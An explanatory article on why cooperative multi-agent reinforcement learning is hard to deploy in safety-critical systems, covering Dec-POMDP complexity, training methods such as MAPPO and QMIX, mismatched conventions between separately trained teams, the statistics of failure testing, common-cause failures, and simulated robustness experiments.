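# Why cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is hard to deploy in safety-critical systems

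## What cooperative multi-agent learning is, and what safety-critical use demands

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is machine learning in which several controllers, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent might be a warehouse robot, a car, a drone, or a road sign that sets its own speed limit. The agents usually share a single score, and training changes their behaviour to raise it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) lists warehouse robots, traffic signals, self-driving cars and power systems among the applications. Most of this work stays in simulation. Some systems have been deployed, including one that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, but few operate where a failure could injure people or cut off an essential service.

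Three problems make cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning hard to deploy in safety-critical systems. A trained team can break down when one member fails, people often cannot explain what the team as a whole is doing, and if the team causes harm, it may be unclear who is responsible. All three problems stem partly from how such teams learn.

### Learning with one robot

A single robot in a warehouse can learn to deliver shelves by trial and error. At any moment the warehouse is in some state, which includes where the robot and the shelves are and which orders are open. The robot takes an action, such as moving forward or lifting a shelf. The state changes, and the robot receives a reward, a number that the designer's program computes, for instance 1 for a delivered shelf and 0 for everything else. The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. At first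 the policy is close to random, and the robot receives almost no reward. When a run of actions happens to end in a delivery, the learning program makes those actions more likely in those situations. After a great many attempts the robot delivers shelves reliably, even though the designer has specified only what counts as success and not how to achieve it.

The reward comes late, after a long chain of moves, so many methods have the robot estimate how good each move is before the outcome arrives. The estimate Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, corrects the estimate after every step:

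Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a delivery 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an immediate one. Suppose the robot values a move at 0.50, gets no reward for it, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 0.80. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to about 0.53. Over many runs, these corrections carry the value of a delivery back along the route that led to it. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, raising those that led to high reward.

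### From one robot to a team

A warehouse might also have a second robot and an aisle too narrow for the two to pass. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated warehouse of roughly this kind. Each robot can move forward, turn left or right, and load or unload a shelf, and the team earns no reward until a robot has completed a delivery. Each robot observes only a three-by-three grid of cells, so two robots that enter an aisle from opposite ends cannot see each other until they are almost touching.

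The standard model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by eight components, which in slightly altered lettering are ⟨N, S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩:

- N is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- S is the set of states the whole warehouse can be in.
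- A is the set of joint actions, each naming one action for every agent. Four actions per robot give 16 pairs.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action.
- R is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- Ω is the set of observations the agents can receive.
- O determines which observation each agent receives in which state.
- γ is the discount factor.

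Each agent i has its own policy πᵢ, which maps the history of that agent's observations and actions to its next action. History matters because a view of nine cells does not reveal that the other robot drove into the aisle ten seconds ago. Policies that react to the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse, as Amato points out. The policies of all agents together form the joint policy π, and training looks for the joint policy with the highest value of

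J(π) = E [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J(π) is the total reward the team collects from a typical starting state, with later rewards discounted, averaged over all possible random outcomes (the E, for expectation). Because it is an average, a joint policy that crashes two robots once in ten thousand runs can still have an excellent J(π), particularly if the designer gave crashes no separate penalty.

### Training together, acting apart

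Most current methods train the team in a simulator, where the learning program can access the true state and every robot's observations and actions. After training, each robot acts only on its own observations. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. It is practical because a simulator can supply information that no robot on the warehouse floor will have.

Engineers often simplify training further by giving every robot a copy of the same network, a practice called parameter sharing. Each robot's experience then improves all of them, and there are fewer parameters to train. *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues, 2022) attributes shorter training times to this smaller number of parameters. The robots can still behave differently, because their observations differ and designers commonly give each copy an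 identity number as input. However, any flaw in the network is present in every robot, and Li and colleagues list parameter sharing among the standard practices that can make a team less robust.

A shared reward does not show how much each agent contributed. Suppose robot A carries a shelf out of the aisle while robot B waits at the entrance, and the team earns 1. The reward is the same whether B helped by keeping out of the way or was merely idle. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it applies to blame as well. Schmidt and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that causes a crash, where training ought to penalise only that vehicle. Designers can instead write a separate reward for each agent, but a reward that correctly measures one agent's contribution is hard to construct.

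*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced an influential answer, a method called COMA. It uses a central value estimate, available only in training, to compare B's action with the alternatives while holding A's action fixed. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 if B waits and 0.2 if B drives in, and B's current policy does each half the time. The baseline is then 0.5, so waiting earns B a credit of 0.3, and driving in would have earned −0.3. These credits are only as accurate as the learned value estimate. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar credit problem in newer systems, teams of language models in which a shared final reward updates every member as if all had contributed equally, even when one did most of the work. Its remedy is to compute what the team would have scored with one member removed.

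Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is among the most widely used training methods. It trains a policy network, which selects actions from local observations, and a value network, which predicts the team's future reward and may use global information because it is used only in training. After the team has run for a while with its current policy, the learning program compares the outcome with the value network's predictions. It raises the probability of actions that led to a better outcome than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. A clipping rule keeps each update small. With a 20% limit, for example, raising an action's probability from 0.10 to above 0.12 doesn't improve the training objective any further until the team collects new data. In the basic form that Amato describes, the gap between outcome and prediction is one number for the whole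 team, so MAPPO relies on averaging over many runs to resolve much of the credit problem.

In QMIX, each agent has a network that estimates how good each of its own actions is. During training, a mixing network combines the estimates for the chosen actions into a single value for the team. The learning program corrects this team value much as in the Q-learning formula above, and the correction flows back through the mixing network to each agent, which implicitly divides the credit among them. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the mixing network non-negative weights, so the team value can never fall when one agent's value rises. If every agent picks its own best action, the result is therefore also the best joint action according to the mixed estimate, and the mixing network is no longer needed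 after training. But the restriction prevents QMIX from representing some team values correctly. In the narrow aisle, driving in is right for B if A waits and wrong if A drives in at the same moment. If QMIX settles on "A goes, B waits", its estimate for "B goes, A waits" can be no higher than its estimate for a collision, although the two arrangements are equally good.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared MAPPO and QMIX in games, where losing does no harm. In six football scenarios, MAPPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. The gap was small on most maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark, but on one of the hardest MAPPO won 88% of games and QMIX 9%. A variant of MAPPO whose value network had only local information did nearly as well on most maps, which suggests that central information in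 training matters less than its popularity implies.

### Why engineers want it, and what they use instead

The first attraction of giving each robot its own policy is scale. A central controller that learns one policy for all the robots has to choose among all joint actions, and with four actions per robot there are 16 of these for two robots and more than a million for ten. Traffic can involve hundreds or thousands of vehicles, and Schmidt and colleagues consider a simple central learner impossible to train at that size. With separate policies, each robot chooses among only its own four actions. It can also decide on the spot when radio links are slow or missing, and there is no central computer whose failure would halt the whole fleet. However, a central controller with perfect communication has more information and can outperform separate policies at the task itself.

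A learned team has to beat conventional control. In a warehouse, a central planner can compute routes for the whole fleet and reserve each stretch of aisle for one robot at a time. Rule-based control follows instructions that engineers write by hand, such as letting loaded robots go first, keeping robots out of occupied aisles, or holding a traffic signal green for 40 seconds. Power networks and industrial plants often use model predictive control, in which the controller uses a mathematical model of the system to compute the sequence of actions predicted to work best over the next stretch of time. It carries out only the first action, measures the result and computes again. Engineers can write limits, such as a maximum voltage, directly into the calculation.

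These methods have known weaknesses. Planning for a large fleet takes heavy computation, hand-written rules work badly in situations their writers did not foresee, and a predictive controller is no better than its model. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives data-centre cooling as an example of a system too complex to model properly. But an engineer can usually point to the rule, reservation or limit that is supposed to prevent a given accident, which is not possible with a trained network. Learned control also often replaces a system that already works, and according to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the owners usually set a minimum performance that the first policy must reach before they grant access to the system.

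### What a safety-critical operator has to show

An operator of a safety-critical system needs to set a tolerable rate of dangerous failures and have evidence that the system stays below it. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT reaches about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, an operator needs about three million hours without a failure. A thousand robots running day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months, but this calculation assumes that their failures are independent, which is doubtful when they all run copies of one network.

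Research on MARL rarely produces evidence of this type. Papoudakis and colleagues ran 100 episodes at each evaluation point, which is sound for comparing algorithms, but even 100 flawless episodes would only rule out failure rates above about 3%. Amato cites a review of 75 papers on cooperative MARL in which a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Studies also usually measure average reward, whereas an operator may care most about the worst case. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed counting the violations of each safety constraint separately. They noted that this is hard to do from historical data, because violations are rare in the logs and operators often take the constraints for granted without writing them down.

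The operator's staff must also be able to understand what the system is doing and override it. An override for a single machine can be as simple as a stop button, but stopping one robot in a team changes the situation for all the others. If a technician switches A off and it halts in the aisle, B faces a teammate behaving in a way that B never encountered in training, and B's policy may have no sensible response. So staff need to understand something of how the robots behave together before they can intervene safely.

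Finally, someone must be accountable for any harm the system causes. If the system follows hand-written rules, an investigator can ask who wrote and approved them. The robots in a learned team share a network that may have been trained with a reward designed by one company and a simulator from another, and an operator decided where to use the team. The decision that led to a collision may not appear in any of these parties' documents.

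### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

How much this evidence is worth depends on whether the policy still changes. A frozen policy stops learning once it is in use. It can still respond to events and, if its network has a memory, take account of what happened a minute ago, but the same history always leads to the same action or the same probabilities. All test hours therefore count as evidence about the same policy, and Li and colleagues define robustness for a fixed policy of this kind. However, a frozen policy cannot relearn when its environment changes, for example as pumps lose efficiency and motors wear.

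A policy that keeps learning in use can adapt, but it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, on equipment that can break. This is harder in a team, because A's behavior in the aisle changes while B is learning it. Rashid and colleagues note that independent learners may never converge for this reason. The three million hours from the example above would also provide little evidence about next week's policy, and an approval would cover a version of the system that is no longer in use.

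Retraining in batches lies between the two. In the scheme that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe, a first policy is trained on logs from the old controller, and each later policy is trained on logs from the one before it. Each version can stay frozen while it is in service, so the operator can test it before release. But every release is a new policy, and in a team with parameter sharing it reaches all the robots at once unless the operator staggers the release. If the release is staggered, robots running the old and new versions have to share an aisle, although the two versions have never trained together.

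## Mathematical results on joint policies and on proving them safe

Robots A and B would be hard to coordinate even if their engineers had a perfect model of the warehouse. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by asking whether any joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP can collect an expected total reward of at least K over a horizon of T steps. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. "Complete" means that the question is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

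It follows, without any unproven assumption, that no algorithm can answer every such question in polynomial time. Most researchers also believe that some problems in NEXP cannot be solved in exponential time (EXP ≠ NEXP). If they are right, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

| Who decides, and on what information | Complexity over a short horizon | Worst-case running time |
|---|---|---|
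| One controller that sees the full state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One controller with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known methods |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial view | NEXP-complete | More than exponential, unless EXP = NEXP |

The jump in the last row comes from A and B having separate views. Amato notes that if they could share every observation instantly, without penalty or noise, the problem would become the one in the middle row.

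A shorter proof by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in the conference version of the same paper, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares on a large board at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match; if they are neighbours, the tiles must be compatible; and the corner square needs one particular tile. The team loses a point for any violation. The agents can avoid every penalty only if both follow the same correct tiling of the entire board. Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a board about a million squares wide, which has about a trillion squares, so a short problem description can define an enormous puzzle.

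The robots in the aisle face a milder version of this game. B needs an action for every sequence of observations it might make, and that action has to suit whatever A does based on its own observations, which B cannot see. Suppose each robot has four actions and sees only whether the cell ahead is free or blocked. Over three steps, there are seven possible observation sequences, so each robot has 4⁷ = 16,384 policies, and together they have about 268 million joint policies. Over ten steps, the number of joint policies has 1,232 digits.

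### Why good solutions are still possible

A worst-case result describes the hardest instances, and a real warehouse may not resemble the tiling game. Guaranteeing a policy within a fixed margin of the optimum is also NEXP-hard, as Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) point out in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**. Yet on a benchmark in which robots push boxes, with horizons of up to 100 steps, their planner found policies whose value was only 1% below an upper limit on what any team could achieve. The planner saved time by considering only policies that depend on the last few observations and by discarding unpromising partial plans. The upper limit came from an easier version of the problem in which the agents periodically learn the true state.

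Some types of problem are also easier. If each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and its own sensors, and the agents' observations together reveal the full state, the question is only NP-complete, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). This doesn't help in a narrow aisle, where A physically blocks B. If the agents share certain information and the problem meets further technical conditions, an algorithm in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) finds near-optimal team policies in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only somewhat faster than polynomial time.

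*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) considers problems in which only the starting state is uncertain. It introduces benchmarks with up to millions of states and a planner that improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. The planner stops at a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own part alone. This policy can be much worse than the best joint policy. For example, if two robots keep left in an aisle where keeping right would be faster, neither can switch sides alone without causing a collision.

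All these results are about expected reward, so they do not rule out rare collisions.

### The number of joint actions

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers that set speed limits on signs along Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Each controller chooses among five limits, from 30 to 70 miles per hour. Together they have 5⁶⁷, or about 7 × 10⁴⁶, joint actions, and each additional sign would multiply that number by five. A computer checking a billion joint actions per second would need about 2 × 10³⁰ years to check them all for a single moment of traffic.

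The controllers choose one at a time, starting with the sign furthest downstream, instead of searching this list. They all use the same policy, each with its own local traffic data, and each picks from at most five options. This makes the system practical to run, but testers can still try only a tiny fraction of the combinations. They have to rely on some regularity in the problem, such as each sign interacting mainly with its neighbours.

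Learning theorists call this growth the "curse of multiagency" and have found ways around part of it. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an algorithm for games in which the environment may differ somewhat from the simulator. The number of samples it needs depends on the largest single action set instead of the product of all of them, so 5 would replace 5⁶⁷. Earlier algorithms had achieved this for games without such a mismatch. In exchange, halving the permitted error multiplies Wang's sample bound by 16, compared with 4 for an earlier bound. Wang's bound still grows with the number of states, which often rises exponentially with the number of robots.

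More importantly for teams, the theorem does not guarantee a good joint policy, because the algorithm looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a set of joint recommendations where no player can do better by ignoring its own while the others follow theirs. Two robots that both keep to the slower side of an aisle satisfy this condition.

### Learning while the others learn

When several agents learn at once, each faces an environment that keeps changing because the others' behavior changes. Suppose robots A and B share a narrow aisle. The team gets a reward of 1 if one drives in while the other waits, −1 if both drive in, and 0 if both wait. If A waits 80% of the time, B's average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for driving in and 0.2 for waiting. If A later waits only half the time, those averages become 0 and 0.5, so B's best action switches from driving in to waiting solely because A's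 behavior changed.

Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. It can make policies cycle. If both robots start out waiting 80% of the time, driving in has the higher value for each, and both policies shift towards it. The robots begin to collide, waiting becomes the better action, and both policies shift back. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports that the problem is worse with more agents and when agents know less about each other's policies. Training with central information reduces it, but Amato notes that no known learning algorithm is certain to reach the best joint policy when agents have only partial views. Some policy gradient methods reach a local optimum under mild assumptions.

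Once training ends and the engineers freeze all the policies, agents no longer have to learn alongside teammates whose policies keep changing. But each policy now suits the particular teammates it trained with.

### Conventions and mixed teams

A wider aisle lets two oncoming robots pass if both keep left or both keep right. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for a collision, so neither side is better. Early chance events in training lead both robots to keep left in one run and both to keep right in another. Each pair then passes every time, but if an operator combines a robot from one pair with a robot from the other, they always collide.

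| Average reward | Partner from run 1 (keeps left) | Partner from run 2 (keeps right) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot from run 1 (keeps left) | 1 | 0 |
| Robot from run 2 (keeps right) | 0 | 1 |

This table is a small cross-play matrix. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), such a matrix lists the expected reward J(πᵢ, πⱼ) for each pair of policies i and j, and is used to identify conventions. The diagonal holds the scores that studies of jointly trained teams normally report. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) also reports the average of the other entries, which is the score with unfamiliar partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the case where training picks a side at random, so separately trained robots crash half the time when paired.

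Conventions can be much less obvious than keeping left. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a simulated kitchen, agents trained together learned to use an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish, and none of the training methods tested solved the problem. Agents that did not learn together may depend less on such private signals. Amato cites an evaluation in which language models with no training on the task did not seem to do worse when their partner changed. The language models matched trained agents in the original kitchen game, where everything is visible, but reached only about half the best score in Hanabi, a card game with hidden information.

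So if a technician replaces A with a robot from a new training run, the new pair can fail even if both robots had perfect records with their original partners. With five independent two-way conventions, such as which side to keep to and who yields at a junction, two separate runs would agree on all five only once in 32 times. Retraining from the old network may preserve the conventions, but the reward does not enforce them. Engineers can train the new version alongside frozen copies of the old one, or write the conventions as fixed rules. They should also test mixed fleets, because updating ten interchangeable robots one at a time takes the fleet through nine mixtures of old and new, and tests of the all-old and all-new fleets cover none of them.

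### How much testing is enough

The earlier estimate of three million failure-free hours follows from the rule of three. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, an operator needs about 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, or 3,400 years of one system running continuously. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours in total.

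Running 1,000 robots for an hour gives about 1,000 hours of evidence on worn wheel motors, because each robot has its own motor. It gives only one hour of evidence on gridlock across the whole building, because there is only one team. If no gridlock occurs in that hour, the 95% upper bound on its rate is three per hour, which is too high to be useful. The robots also share a floor plan, a radio network, a mix of orders and a learned policy, so if none of these happens to cause trouble during that hour, all 1,000 robots benefit from the same luck.

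If the outcomes of any two tests have correlation ρ, a standard approximation is that n tests are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.01, 1,000 robot-hours are worth about 91 independent hours, and with ρ at 0.1 they are worth about 10. Operators rarely know ρ for dangerous failures, because they have seen too few of them to estimate it. Running the fleet in many buildings and seasons lowers the correlation more than adding robots to one building does.

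Retraining further reduces the usable evidence. Suppose a company runs teams in 1,000 buildings and releases a newly trained policy every month. Each version collects about 730,000 team-hours. Even if the buildings are fully independent and nothing goes wrong, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 40 times the 10⁻⁷ target. Hours from earlier versions are still good evidence about the parts that stayed the same, such as brakes and maps. To count them for the new policy as well, the company needs a separate reason to believe that retraining left its dangerous behaviour unchanged. Such a reason is hard to find because retraining may have altered the agents' conventions.

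### Independent and shared failures

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* lists robustness among the advantages of multi-agent systems, since one faulty agent need not make the others fail. The extent of this advantage depends on whether the agents fail independently. If each of ten agents independently fails with probability 0.01 in a certain situation, all ten fail with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But if they run identical deterministic policies and receive the same input, they all do the same thing, so the probability that all ten fail is 0.01. Such common-cause failures have occurred in real automated fleets.

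Sometimes a single failure is enough to cause harm, for instance when one stalled robot blocks the only aisle. If ten units each fail independently with probability 1%, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With identical units and inputs, it is still 1%. The average number of failed units is 0.1 in both cases. Identical policies thus make failures rarer but cause all the units to fail together, which is a bad trade-off for a system that relies on some units to cover for others.

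Real teams fall in between, because robots in different places seldom receive exactly the same input. Reliability engineers often assume that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a cause that disables all the units, such as an error in the network, a wrong map or a faulty software release. Even if β is only 1%, the probability that all ten fail is about β times the 0.01 failure probability of a single unit, or 10⁻⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times the independent figure.

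Giving the robots different policies would reduce this risk. However, policies trained separately may follow different conventions, so the engineers have to train the policies together. Joint training can give the policies shared weaknesses, particularly if it all takes place in one simulator.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Engineers often argue for the safety of a machine by showing that each part meets its own specification. For teams, this argument has a gap. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, express it with a test F that returns true if behaviour meets a specification and false if it does not. They call a property of the team emergent when

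F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

where ∧ means "and". The dangerous case is the one in which every individual policy passes and the joint policy π fails. By their account, a designer starts with a goal for the whole system, divides it into goals for individual agents, and then derives a policy from each of these. The division can lose part of the original goal, so every agent may meet its own specification while the team does not do what the designer wanted.

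The speed limit signs on Interstate 24 are a practical example. US rules for traffic signs allow a drop of at most 10 miles per hour between neighbouring signs in a slowdown. Limits of 70, 50 and 30 in a row break this rule even though each is permitted on its own, so checking the signs one at a time would miss the violation. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the controllers for smooth slowdowns in training, but violations remained possible, so they added a fixed rule that blocks them.

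The argument shows that checking each part separately can miss a danger, but not how often this happens. The experiments by Altmann and colleagues use two small grid worlds with two agents each. In one, the agents start on opposite sides of a bottleneck and each has to get through to the other's side. Each agent developed its policy without observing the other, much as if the two came from different vendors, so the results are more relevant to mixed fleets than to robots that trained as a team. The problem is not specific to learning, since two hand-written controllers can also block each other in an aisle.

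Checks on individual agents can also be enough if the designer chooses the right ones. Suppose a reservation system never assigns the same stretch of aisle to two robots at once, and each robot provably stays within its reserved stretch. Then no two robots can collide, however many there are and however they learned to drive. The step rule on Interstate 24 works similarly, because it concerns only neighbouring signs and each controller receives its downstream neighbour's choice before making its own. Proofs of this type depend on guards outside the learned policy, and they cover only the property the designer specified. The reservation system rules out collisions, but two robots can still wait forever for each other's stretch.

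## Simulation experiments on failing agents, noisy sensors and robust training

A team of robots can become less productive when one robot's sensors fail, even if a reservation system keeps the robots from colliding. Researchers study this mostly in simulators, where they can disturb one agent and measure how much the team's performance drops. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an early and often-cited study, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained a team with QMIX to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II, then falsified one agent's observations. They used a second learning program to find which action by that agent would hurt the team most, and altered the agent's observations just enough to make its own network choose that action. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4.

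*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, describes rewards for damage and kills as well as wins, scaled so that the maximum is about 20. A team that never wins can therefore keep almost half its reward, so average reward can make a total failure look like a partial one.

The alterations were small, adding up to 8.3 on average across 96 inputs that each range from −1 to 1. That is about the same as pushing four inputs from one end of their range to the other. The attackers needed access to the agent's network, so an ordinary sensor fault would be less precisely targeted. But the targeting may not have mattered much, because Lin and colleagues also report a figure of 3.4%, apparently a win rate, for a victim that acts at random. They point out that QMIX's central value estimate assumes every agent takes its best action, so it predicts the team's reward poorly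 when one agent doesn't.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found similar weaknesses in QMIX and MAPPO, though MAPPO was somewhat more robust. In its most damaging test, altering only 10% of the total reward during training produced teams that fled from their opponents and never won. These early experiments showed that the problem exists, but they used a few battle scenarios and mostly deliberate attacks.

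### A larger test with 13 disturbances

Li and colleagues tested teams on 18 tasks closer to engineering practice.

| Environment | What the agents control | Tasks | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Two hands with 24 degrees of freedom each, which push, stack, turn or throw objects | 6 | About 80 |
| Quadrotors | Small drones that hold formations, avoid obstacles or swap places | 6 | About 1,600 |
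| Traffic | Signals at 25 intersections, or the speeds of vehicles in a line | 3 | About 1,000 |
| Grid voltage | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters | 3 | About 200 |

The paper calls these "real-world environments" because they model real robots or use real traffic and grid data, but all the tests took place in simulation.

The researchers used three training methods: MAPPO; its relative HAPPO, which gives every agent its own network; and MADDPG, an older method that adds random noise to the agents' actions during training. They changed one training setting at a time, which gave 34 set-ups, and trained each on 18 tasks with five random seeds, or 3,060 teams on this count. They evaluated each team 27 times: once undisturbed, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times after one. This gives the 82,620 experiments in the paper's headline. The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics cards, or 26 years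 on a single card.

Six of the 13 disturbances affect what agents observe, by adding random noise, an error chosen to mislead the agent at that moment, or an error from a program that has learned to cause lasting damage. Each of these three types has a mild version for all agents and a stronger version for one. Six more affect actions in the same pattern, replacing some of an agent's actions with random, immediately harmful or strategically harmful ones. The last changes the environment, for instance by varying solar output between 70% and 130% of normal, and the recorded result is the worst of 50 runs.

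For actions, the mild version replaces each agent's chosen action about 10% of the time, and the stronger version replaces one agent's action about 20% of the time. An appendix describes the learned attack on a single agent as permanent, so it is the closest of the 13 to a robot that has failed for good. None of them simulates a robot that stops, which is what B would face if a technician switched A off in the aisle. Some ranges of the environmental disturbance also change the reward formula, such as the penalty for a collision, so a lower score may partly reflect different scoring.

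### Robustness and resilience

Li and colleagues separate two properties that earlier work often confused. Robustness is how well a fixed joint policy performs while a disturbance lasts, and resilience is how well it performs from the situation that the disturbance leaves behind:

J_robust(π) = E over u ~ U, s₀ ~ ρ₀ and runs of π under u [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

J_resilience(π) = E over u ~ U, s_u ~ ρ_u and undisturbed runs of π from s_u [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

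U is the set of disturbances and u is one of them. The first formula starts from an ordinary state s₀ and keeps u active throughout. The second starts in a disturbed state s_u, at the moment the disturbance ends, and adds up the rewards from then on. Suppose robot A's position sensor is faulty for ten minutes and the robots end up jammed together. Robustness covers the deliveries they make during those ten minutes, while resilience covers the deliveries they make after the sensor recovers, starting from the jam. This definition of resilience assumes that the fault goes away, so it doesn't describe a team that has to keep working with a permanently broken member.

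Like J(π), both formulas are averages and can hide rare disasters. They also leave out recovery time, which a power grid operator might care about more than total reward.

A team can cope poorly during a disturbance but recover well afterwards, or the reverse. In one test, two quadrotors with slightly falsified observations got near their targets but could not hold position. Once the interference ended, they flew to their targets without difficulty. In another test, two quadrotors coped with extra obstacles, apart from minor collisions, but had trouble when they then started close to the target, where the disturbance had left them. One accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. They had trained from starting points farther away. The researchers attribute the trouble to histories that resemble those from training but require a slightly different response. Training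 from a wider range of starting positions might help with this problem, but it would do little against falsified observations.

### What good normal performance predicts

Teams that scored well undisturbed also tended to score well under mild disturbances. As disturbances took away a larger share of the reward, this link weakened almost linearly (the correlation for that trend was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience). A benchmark score therefore helps somewhat in predicting how a team will handle slight sensor noise, but helps little in predicting how it will handle severe faults, which safety engineers worry about most.

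Robustness to one type of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Correlations between the categories of disturbance (to observations, actions and the environment) were significantly lower than correlations within them, which is a weaker result than the paper's description of the categories as "uncorrelated". The same was true of disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. This matches earlier experience with M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG that was trained against small disturbances to every agent but failed when there was a large disturbance to a single agent. An engineer who shows that a fleet of robots tolerates slight noise in every camera still has to test it with one badly broken camera.

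The three training methods had similar overall robustness, but MADDPG handled disturbed actions better, while MAPPO and HAPPO handled disturbed observations better. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise used in its training. This noise means its agents continue to train with actions that differ from the ones they chose, whereas MAPPO's policies become nearly deterministic as training proceeds.

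### Tuning, and the traffic and voltage tasks

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting had a larger effect than switching between the three methods. On average, choosing the best settings for each task improved normal cooperation by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. For individual settings, the paper measures change relative to the gap between an untrained team and one trained with default settings. If the averages above use the same measure, a team that scores 10 untrained and 60 with default settings would score about 77 with a 34.8% improvement.

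These figures probably overstate the benefit of tuning, because the researchers chose the best settings by their combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience under the same disturbances used to report the gains. Operators should expect smaller gains under other disturbances. The gains from "early stopping" are probably overstated too, since it saves the version of the team that does best on these tests instead of the final one. It raised robustness by 13.6% on average, and cooperation and resilience by less than 3%. Still, tuning also raised robustness by 65.8% in teams trained with ERNIE, a method that discourages large changes in action after small changes in observation, so tuning remains useful even with a robust training method.

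Some of the advice is less settled than the paper's summary table suggests. Using the Leaky ReLU activation function and removing GAE, a common technique for estimating advantages, each improved results when tested separately, but both had negative weights in a later analysis of settings used together. Letting the value network learn faster than the policy networks helped in both analyses.

The effect of parameter sharing depends on the task. With other settings unchanged, it lowered cooperation, robustness and resilience on average across the 18 tasks. According to the researchers, this is because a shared network has trouble learning different roles and is more exposed when a disturbance affects other agents that run the same policy. On a standard simulated locomotion benchmark, separate networks scored 41% higher than shared ones in one task and 47% higher in another. In a StarCraft battle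 with three agents, however, the score was 18.6 with sharing and 11.6 without it.

The traffic and voltage tasks fall on opposite sides of this divide. In the traffic tasks, the agents have similar observations and goals, and parameter sharing helped when combined with the other best settings. The paper is somewhat inconsistent here, because its main text lists traffic among the environments where sharing is a hindrance. The researchers also left out a signal network based on Monaco because its intersections have different observations and actions. Their traffic result therefore covers the case where sharing is most likely to work, while real cities are more like Monaco.

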